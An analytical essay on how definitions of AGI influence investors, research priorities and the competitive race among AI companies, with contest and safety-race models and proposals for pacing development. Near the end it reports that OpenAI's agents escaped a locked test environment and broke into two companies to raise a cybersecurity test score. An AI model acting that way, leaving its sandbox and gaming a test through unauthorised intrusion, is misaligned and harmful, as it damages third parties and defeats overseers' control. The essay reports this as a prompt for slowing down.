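Most people who have put money into AI never had a contract that mentioned AGI, but a definition could still influence them. It can suggest that the market will be very large, give funders a number to track, or make some research methods look like progress toward AGI and others look like distractions.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which lets investors estimate the size of the market. Such systems would compete with workers, and American employers pay more than $9 trillion a year in wages. A company that collected 1 per cent of that would take in over $90 billion a year. Even if an investor gave this a one in ten chance, the expected revenue would be $9 billion a year, far more than from a start-up that was certain to earn $1 billion. Legg and Hutter's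 formula defines intelligence more exactly, but investors can't use it to estimate revenue.

An investor who can't judge a research paper can still see whether a score has improved, which is part of the appeal of GDPval, the ARC puzzles and the falling prediction error in the scaling laws.

If AGI means doing office work, teaching a model to fill in spreadsheets counts as progress toward it, but teaching a robot to fold laundry does not. Both would count under Nilsson's employment test. Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that the definitions companies choose affect what outsiders measure and what the companies prioritize. They infer this from the wording of the definitions and do not trace any company's budget, so their claim remains a hypothesis.

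### How a promise becomes a requirement

In his 1993 doctoral thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente explained how talk about the future can commit people to building it. Engineers promise that a technology will do something valuable. If enough people believe them, companies and governments put the technology on their agendas and set aside money and staff for it. Building it is then no longer optional, because the engineers have to deliver and other companies have to join in or explain why they haven't.

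Moore's law is the usual example of a prediction that came true partly because people acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers used his prediction as a timetable, and each planned its next factory to keep pace because it assumed its competitors would do the same.

Chip makers could tell when they had fallen behind by counting the components on a chip, but there is no equivalent count for AGI. Although scaling laws gave laboratories a curve against which to track their models' prediction error, nobody has worked out what level of error would amount to AGI.

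Meta's adoption of the goal fits van Lente's account. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the company would build general intelligence. He told The Verge that it was important to say so because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. In the same interview, he admitted that he had no short definition of AGI. A company can apparently use the term to help recruit researchers without defining it.

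### The deep hype argument

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on van Lente's work to explain why investors keep funding AGI even though it has no agreed definition. Ordinary hype about a technology rises quickly and often ends in disappointment, but "deep hype" promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so investors never reach a point when they can check whether the promise was kept.

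On this account, uncertainty is useful to the people promoting AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Promoters can fill each gap with a vivid story about the future, and listeners do not treat the story as fiction because it comes from scientists and engineers. A technology with one narrow purpose, such as insulin, leaves little room for this, because its promoters can't easily find another purpose if it fails. They can propose almost any purpose for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Such a promise appeals to venture capitalists, who look for a few enormous successes and accept a high risk of failure.

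Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and its evidence is a selection of essays, interviews and company documents, some of which ChatGPT helped to find. These texts show what promoters said but not why anyone paid. To find that out, a researcher would need to interview investors, or compare companies that talk about AGI with similar companies that don't. Belsunces Gonçalves also gets the chronology wrong, placing the open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate. The letter came out in March 2023, and Altman testified in May.

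Events have partly contradicted the argument. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", but one of the forecasts in the paper has barely changed. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and fifteen years later he still named 2028, with slightly better odds. Then, in September 2026, two executives announced that AGI had arrived, whereas the argument implies that people who profit from a distant promise should prefer to keep it distant. But neither executive named a test that could prove him wrong, as one would expect from the argument.

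### Public announcements and private reasons

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away" and make this central to their pitch for investment. The two texts it cites for that timing, an essay by Altman and a Microsoft paper on "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, give no such date. But companies do mention AGI when they raise money.

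When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI had almost nothing to sell and announced the deal as support for building beneficial AGI. Microsoft's internal reasons were more practical. A month earlier, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had emailed Satya Nadella that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training large models. He mentioned Google's email autocompletion, which was getting much better, and the six months Microsoft had needed to copy one of Google's language models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. It became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

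Scott did give ambition some of the credit, because he thought the scale of what OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own researchers were attempting was driving the design of their data centres and chips. This is close to van Lente's account, in which people reorganise their engineering around a promise. But anyone who had read only the public announcement would have misjudged why Microsoft paid, and for most investments the announcement is the only evidence we have.

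In March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion under the title "New funding to build towards AGI". Belsunces Gonçalves treats it as money for AGI research and as the largest single round ever raised by a private technology start-up. In the same announcement, OpenAI also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The promise of AGI probably mattered to the main investor, SoftBank. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had told shareholders in 2024 that he expected an AI 10,000 times as smart as people within about ten years, and that he was born to bring it about. But the condition SoftBank attached to the money concerned OpenAI's corporate structure rather than AGI. SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year.

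In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depended on conditions that OpenAI did not name. The Information had reported that OpenAI could meet them by either listing its shares or achieving AGI. If the report was right, meeting a definition of AGI could have released more money than Microsoft had ever invested in the company. A stock market listing would also have released the money, and Amazon would have found that much easier to verify.

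In documents for its own investors, OpenAI warns that money might not matter much after AGI, but also ties AGI to a profit target of about $100 billion. Funders can track progress toward that target, but they would have wanted to track profit anyway.

Spending on data centres is harder to attribute to any definition of AGI. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, and said they looked forward to developing AI "and in particular AGI". Belsunces Gonçalves presents Stargate as hype turned into infrastructure. But the same data centres can also run ChatGPT, and would be useful to OpenAI even if nobody ever built AGI. Microsoft said in the same month that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres in a single year, and its president, Brad Smith, compared AI with electricity.

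### Did the word follow the money?

The rival explanation is that investors paid for revenue and for measured improvements in the models, and that AGI was simply the name companies gave to what they were already selling. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures in January 2026 that support it:

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
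| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 1.9 gigawatts |

Revenue and computing power each grew about tenfold in two years. These figures would have given an investor a reason to pay for more data centres, even with no opinion about AGI. They don't show whether revenue drove the growth in computing power or the reverse. Revenue from new customers pays for more computing power, but a company also needs computing power to train the models that attract customers, and investors have to pay for that in advance.

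The price investors paid also suggests that they considered more than OpenAI's current revenue. The 2025 round valued the company at $300 billion, about 50 times its annualised revenue at the end of 2024. Investors pay that much only when they expect a company to become far larger, and a promise about the future gives them a reason to expect that growth.

Investors will evidently pay a very high price for an AI company that doesn't use the word AGI. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. Its annualised revenue had just passed $5 billion, so investors paid up to 37 times revenue. OpenAI's multiple was higher, but both companies were growing so fast that shifting the date by a few months changes the multiple a great deal. Investors in Anthropic may still have been paying for the idea of AGI,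 because Amodei's promise of millions of tireless geniuses in a data centre is at least as ambitious as the one in OpenAI's charter.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Companies founded on a different idea of intelligence provide a better test. The most prominent is that of Yann LeCun, who rejects the concept of AGI and has published an alternative.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do.

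They think a useful goal must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions fail at least one of these requirements. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, because no system with limited resources could do well in every computable environment. The definition by Hendrycks's group is not consistent, because it calls human abilities general when they are specialised. OpenAI's cannot be assessed, because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks. (The sentence from OpenAI's charter appears twice in their table of failures, once under the wrong authors, and fails for a different reason each time.)

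Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure this intelligence by how fast a system learns new skills. Suppose one system can do 90 tasks and learns a new one each month, while another can do only 10 but learns a new one each day. The first would score far higher today on a fixed list of tasks. After 90 days, though, it can do 93 tasks and the second can do 100, so Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer the second system from the start.

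They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system has limited capacity and training it on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. For example, they say that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what makes a task useful, so somebody still has to choose the tasks, as with every other definition. Learning speed is also hard to compare fairly. A system may learn a task quickly because it adapts well or because it has already seen thousands of similar ones. Chollet tried to separate these two causes with his formula, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that his definition is the closest to theirs.

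They also argue that the new goal "points toward" particular methods, so the paper is a good example of how a definition can favour some research projects. One method is self-supervised learning, where a system learns from the structure of raw data without human labels. Another is building world models, which predict how a scene will change, including what would follow from a possible action, so a system can try out a plan before acting. LeCun favours models that predict a compressed description of the scene and leave out fine detail. For a glass knocked off a table, the useful prediction is that it will fall and probably break, not where each splinter will land.

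Someone could accept the paper's definition, measure how fast language models learn new tasks, and decide to keep building them. The paper's preference for self-supervised learning doesn't count against language models, since it acknowledges that they use that method too. Its case against them depends on a separate argument that errors accumulate, as they do in long freelance projects, until a long answer is almost sure to go wrong. But newer models often notice their mistakes and go back, and in 2026 they produced long mathematical proofs that computers could check.

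LeCun also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, as Chollet does in program search. The paper lists LeCun's affiliation as New York University, but he had announced a company to build world models before it was published.

### A billion dollars for AMI

That company is Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors therefore bought about 23 per cent of the company.

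Revenue cannot explain this investment. In *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), Cathay Capital, one of the investors, describes the money as support for long-term research and hiring. According to TechCrunch's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1.03 billion to build world models*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company would not have a product within three months or revenue within six. The Cyprus Mail (2026) called the financing a test of LeCun's belief that today's language models fall short of human reasoning.

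The investors probably did not back AMI because of LeCun's definition, however. Fortune (2025) reported that AMI was already in talks in December 2025 to raise €500 million at about the same valuation, two months before "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" appeared in print. The round then grew to about €890 million. The paper might have contributed to that increase, but there is no sign that it did.

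AMI did not use the paper's term to describe the deal either. In *Official launch* (2026), the company thanks investors who believe in its vision of "universally intelligent systems". The phrase is odd because AMI's founder had just co-written a paper that calls universal generality a myth, and it suggests that a broad promise still helps to raise money. One investor, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which LeCun's paper criticises, so he evidently did not need to agree with LeCun about definitions to invest.

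LeCun's reputation as a Turing Award winner is a simpler explanation. When the investment firm SBVA (2026) announced its €30 million share of the round, it mentioned him first, then the team's experience at Meta and Google, and then the technology.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded a similar company with the opposite goal in June 2024. The single aim of Safe Superintelligence is to build safe superintelligence. Within three months it had raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, also without a product. Investors gave Sutskever and LeCun about $1 billion each, although Sutskever had championed scaling and LeCun considers language models a dead end. LeCun repeated this view in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

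### Other companies that build world models

LeBrun predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword, and that within six months every company would use the label to raise money. Here are some of the larger deals for companies in this field:

| Company | Founders or team | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for the ImageNet collection of pictures, and colleagues | Raised $230 million by September 2024 |
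| AMI | Yann LeCun and colleagues | Raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 |
| Odyssey | Two engineers from the self-driving car industry | Raised $310 million in June 2026 |
| Emulate | Former Google DeepMind researchers | In talks to raise up to $700 million in September 2026 |

The figures for Odyssey come from *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026), and those for Emulate come from *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). Emulate's founders had worked on Genie, a DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds, so they could show investors results as well as a label.

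Odyssey's founders are much less famous than LeCun or Li, so fame can't fully explain the investment. Investors may have wanted a stake in an alternative to language models in case those stopped improving. They may also have seen practical uses in robots, games and film. Fortune (2026) describes the interest in world models as part of a shift in how researchers think about intelligence, though it traces many of today's projects to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The idea was therefore available for years before investors put large sums into it.

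A company with a different idea of intelligence still needs computing power. On 28 September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chip maker AMD, where Li would become chief scientist. It said it needed to expand and get "closer to the hardware".

These cases cannot show whether the founder or the definition attracted investors, because each company has both. The table also leaves out founders who failed to raise money, including any well-known scientists with unpopular ideas of intelligence and the many unknown founders who promised AGI. A fairer test would take a large sample of pitches, including rejected ones, and compare founders with similar track records who described their goals differently. Venture capital firms have this data but rarely publish it.

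### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Most researchers who answered the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did not believe that scaling leads to AGI, even though definitions and money may have pushed research towards scaling.

The survey was part of a larger study by the association, the field's main scientific society. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and the society also surveyed its wider community. AAAI (2025) reports that about 67 per cent of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. North America accounted for 53 per cent, Asia for 20 per cent and Europe for 19 per cent. About a fifth were students.

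Seventy-six per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered current approaches in general.

The 76 per cent may not be a percentage of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, for example, and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body. If a third chose AGI, the result would represent the views of about 160 people, with a random error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is too small to cast doubt on the majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because people who dislike talk of AGI may have been especially likely to choose the topic or to skip it.

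The other answers suggest that the result did not come from hostility to AI. Most of these researchers wanted to continue the work, but many expected it to need different methods. According to The Decoder, 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety measures were in place, and 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies built. Van der Weij reports in a short post on the forum LessWrong that 77 per cent gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

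Models that write out their reasoning have since become much better, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Few experts had been confident of anything like this. Sarma and colleagues cite a separate 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at only 30 per cent, and another quarter put it at 81 per cent.

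This is a good reason to trust experts' pessimism less, but it doesn't prove the 76 per cent wrong. The recent systems combine larger models with additional training in reasoning, and it is unclear from the survey question whether that counts as a "current approach". Respondents also had no agreed definition of AGI. Peter Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, contributed to the study's chapter on the subject. A respondent who shared his view and one who required a machine to do every human job would have been answering different questions.

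### Whether research has narrowed

Researchers who doubted scaling were not necessarily free to work on something else. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos used the text of papers on a large public archive to measure how varied the field was. They found that its diversity had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than papers from universities, and were cited more. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on social effects and on uses such as health.

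Diversity here depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics and how different the topics are. One common measure adds up, for every pair of topics, the product of their shares and the distance between them. Imagine a field with just two topics, at a distance of 1:

| | Deep learning papers | Other papers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 500 | 500 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Later | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |

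Diversity falls by almost two-thirds, even though the number of papers on other methods doubles. A field can therefore become less diverse by this measure while every part of it grows, so a fall in diversity does not show that the alternatives have disappeared.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of resources in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Science, 2023). The proportion of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times the size of those from universities.

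Newer figures show the same pattern. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent the year before. The research group Epoch AI found that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019.

These studies are strong evidence that companies have most of the computing power and build most of the largest models, but weaker evidence that companies cause research to narrow. Researchers who take jobs in industry may already have preferred deep learning, and deep learning would have attracted many people anyway because it worked.

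None of the studies measured the effect of a definition of AGI, and the dates make a large effect unlikely. Klinger and his colleagues found the stagnation in papers from 2020 or earlier, and industry's share of the largest models reached 96 per cent a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the investment announced as funding for AGI came later, so it may have kept research concentrated but can't have started the trend.

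A single company that changed its goal might be more informative than the whole field. In June 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work under a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, and intensified its work on language models. LeCun left for AMI by the end of the year. The name of the goal, the choice of projects and the staff all changed at about the same time, as we would expect if the goal guided the research. But Meta had also released a disappointing language model in April 2025, and falling behind its competitors could have led it to reorganise even without a new goal.

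## How the definition shapes the race between companies

A race needs a finish line that competitors can recognise and a reward for crossing it first. Most markets have neither, so supermarkets can compete for decades without any of them winning, and a chain that opens a shop six months late doesn't lose everything. A threshold definition of AGI gives AI companies a finish line, at least in principle, because a system either is AGI or isn't. If the definition is graded, companies pass through a series of steps instead, and one that is behind on one step can be ahead on the next.

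The reward for reaching AGI first depends on whether AI will soon improve itself. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* defines AGI as AI that could fully automate AI research and development, and suggests that progress in software might then become ten times as fast. At that speed, a company that reached AGI three months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate during its lead. If progress only doubled in speed, the company would make six months' worth. Measured speedups are closer to doubling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

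The rival is still only three months behind in calendar time, as long as it speeds up by the same factor when it reaches the same point. Being first is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible in those three months, or if the acceleration keeps growing. Slow retraining, costly experiments and diminishing returns could all limit the acceleration, although the presentation concludes that none of them is certain to.

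### A simple contest

Economists often study races for a prize with a model named after Gordon Tullock. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If a company spends x, the others together spend Y and the prize is worth V, the company expects to make:

V × x/(x + Y) − x

It should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1)x, and each one spends:

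x = V × (n − 1)/n²

If two companies compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so it expects to make 50 − 25, or 25. Neither can make more by changing only its own spending. A company that raised its spending to 30 would have a 55 per cent chance of winning but would expect to make only 24.5. With four companies, each spends less, about 19, but the total rises from 50 to 75.

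If only 20 of the 100 depends on being first, and the companies will share the other 80 whatever the order, each spends 5. Spending falls by four-fifths, even though the technology is as valuable as before. A definition of AGI could affect spending by changing how much value executives think depends on being first. An executive who thinks of AGI as a single event may believe that nearly all the value goes to the winner. One who thinks in levels, and expects rivals to reach each level within months of each other, may put the winner's share much lower.

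The model simplifies the race by assuming that the rivals are equal, that everyone knows the value of the prize and that the losers' money is wasted. In practice, a data centre built for the race can also serve paying customers. A definition can change what people believe about the prize without changing the prize itself. If self-improving AI gives the leader a decisive advantage, companies have a reason to race even if nobody uses the term AGI. No one has measured how much of their spending results from the definition.

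### Speed against safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which safety precautions slow teams down. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

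Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger leads by 0.3. If the leader takes too many precautions, the other team will cut its own and overtake. The highest safety level the leader can choose without this happening is its lead divided by the enmity, e, which measures how bad a team thinks losing is compared with a disaster. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If e is 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe.

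Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about the teams' progress can too. A team has more to gain from cutting corners when it knows a rival is just behind than when it has no idea where anyone stands.

These results follow from assuming, without testing, that the first AI decides everything. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and agreements, and assumes that every precaution slows development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that safety can help a company compete. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies usually became much more interested in the practice afterward. This is his account of his own company. He also admits that the strategy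 works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and that its standards are too low to make this worthwhile.

### A counterweight to Google

OpenAI's founders saw themselves as entering a race that Google was winning. In 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the email. Altman did not specify what "it" was, and the founders could agree that Google should not develop AI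 first without agreeing on what would count as developing it.

Musk gave a similar account at the 2026 trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". He traced OpenAI's founding to a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google. Both sides had reasons to shape their accounts, but both identified Google as the rival, and Altman wrote his email years before the lawsuit.

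To act as a counterweight to Google, OpenAI did not have to win the race, only to stay close enough to limit what Google could do. But staying close cost far more than donors were giving, and by 2017 the founders were planning a commercial arm. Musk testified that this arm was supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Both men described AGI as something a company could finish and a person could own, which is how a threshold definition presents it.

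### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

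In the contest model, a promise like this would end the wasteful spending just when the prize seemed nearest. To keep the promise, OpenAI needs a definition of AGI precise enough to support a probability. Shane Legg's estimate of a 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 would meet the promise's threshold for the industry as a whole. Someone who applied Nilsson's employment test, which includes jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, would give a much lower figure. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor was value-aligned, a term that the charter does not define.

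Agreeing on a definition of AGI might still not be enough to make OpenAI's promise to help a rival work. Suppose there is a 65 per cent chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and four companies are equally likely to be first. If "success" means being first, each has about a 16 per cent chance, so the promise applies to none of them. It would apply to a rival far ahead of the others, but companies have most reason to cut corners when the race is close. If "success" means building AGI, whether or not another company does so first, several projects could pass the test at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

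No public record shows OpenAI ever applying the promise. If OpenAI has already begun the "AGI era", as Greg Brockman said in September 2026, no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists the promise, along with the rest of the charter, among the commitments that survived the 2025 restructuring. But the principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not repeat it. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not commit OpenAI to stop competing or give a probability at which it would.

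### From AGI to superintelligence

As AGI came to seem closer, several companies set their sights on superintelligence. They do not all mean the same thing by it.

| Company | Date | Meaning of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | No published definition |
| OpenAI | January 2025 | AI dramatically more capable than even AGI |
| Meta | June 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way |
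| Microsoft | November 2025 | Very advanced AI that serves people, usually specialises in particular problems and stays within limits |

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, to superintelligence, though its official mission still refers only to AGI. A 2023 OpenAI blog post by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defines superintelligence by comparison with AGI, so anyone who is unsure what counts as AGI will also be unsure what counts as superintelligence.

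Meta's definition is the strictest. Taken literally, it excludes a system that beats people at every task but one. Mark Zuckerberg nevertheless wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", citing early signs that Meta's systems were improving themselves.

Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" is nearly the opposite of Meta's. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants systems that concentrate on particular problems. A program that diagnosed diseases far better than any doctor might qualify even if it could do nothing else, though most people would call it narrow AI. Suleyman also rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He announced his superintelligence team nine days after a new contract with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own.

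The companies' goals differ so much that Microsoft could reach superintelligence by its own definition without beating Meta at anything. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has left itself the most freedom, because it has no definition and no other product, so only it can decide when it has finished.

Changing the goal lets companies keep racing after someone claims to have won, but no company gives this reason in its documents. There are also simpler explanations, such as recruitment. An ambitious goal helps attract researchers, and Meta adopted the new name while it was hiring leading researchers from its competitors with enormous pay packages.

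### What would trigger a slowdown

Two companies in the contest would both gain by slowing down together. If each spent 5 instead of 25, each would still have an even chance of the whole prize of 100 and would expect to make 45 instead of 25. The table gives one company's expected profit:

| | Rival spends 5 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends 5 | 45 | 12 |
| Company spends 25 | 58 | 25 |

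A company does better by spending 25 than by spending 5, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

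The companies would also have to agree on when to act. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published in July, does not specify this. It is a single sentence whose signers include Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, comes closer to specifying a trigger for action. OpenAI believes the world may one day have to slow down because AI is accelerating the development of new models too much.

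OpenAI had just responded to a much more concrete trigger. A week before the statement, it revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had moved resources to safety. A company can recognise a break-in without a definition of AGI, but if it waits for a break-in before it acts, something has already gone wrong.

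Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the same incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In November he proposed legislation based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises:

| Principle | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
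| Testing and auditing | Before release and during development, with power to block either |
| Embedded evaluators | All the time |
| Speed limit | When a company has a significantly more capable model that it could use to improve the next one |
| Pacing | When a model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security |

None of these rules depends on the term AGI, but the speed limit concerns much the same event that some definitions of AGI describe. If AGI means AI that could fully automate AI research, then the speed limit, which requires a wait before a new model is allowed to do such research, is a rule for companies approaching AGI.

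Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that models would take six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

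The speed limit also depends on somebody deciding which models are "significantly more capable". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measurement that could help: perplexity, which is another way of expressing the prediction error in the scaling laws. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity on its own private code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and Pachocki wants the laboratories to agree on binding limits.

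Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, objected that each company tests its models on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also reports his evidence that perplexity misses much of what matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same prediction error, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained its extra ability in later training. Kaplan thinks a limit on perplexity alone would push companies to do more of that later training, which may be more dangerous.

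Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In Armstrong's model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Pachocki published the figures to make an agreement possible.

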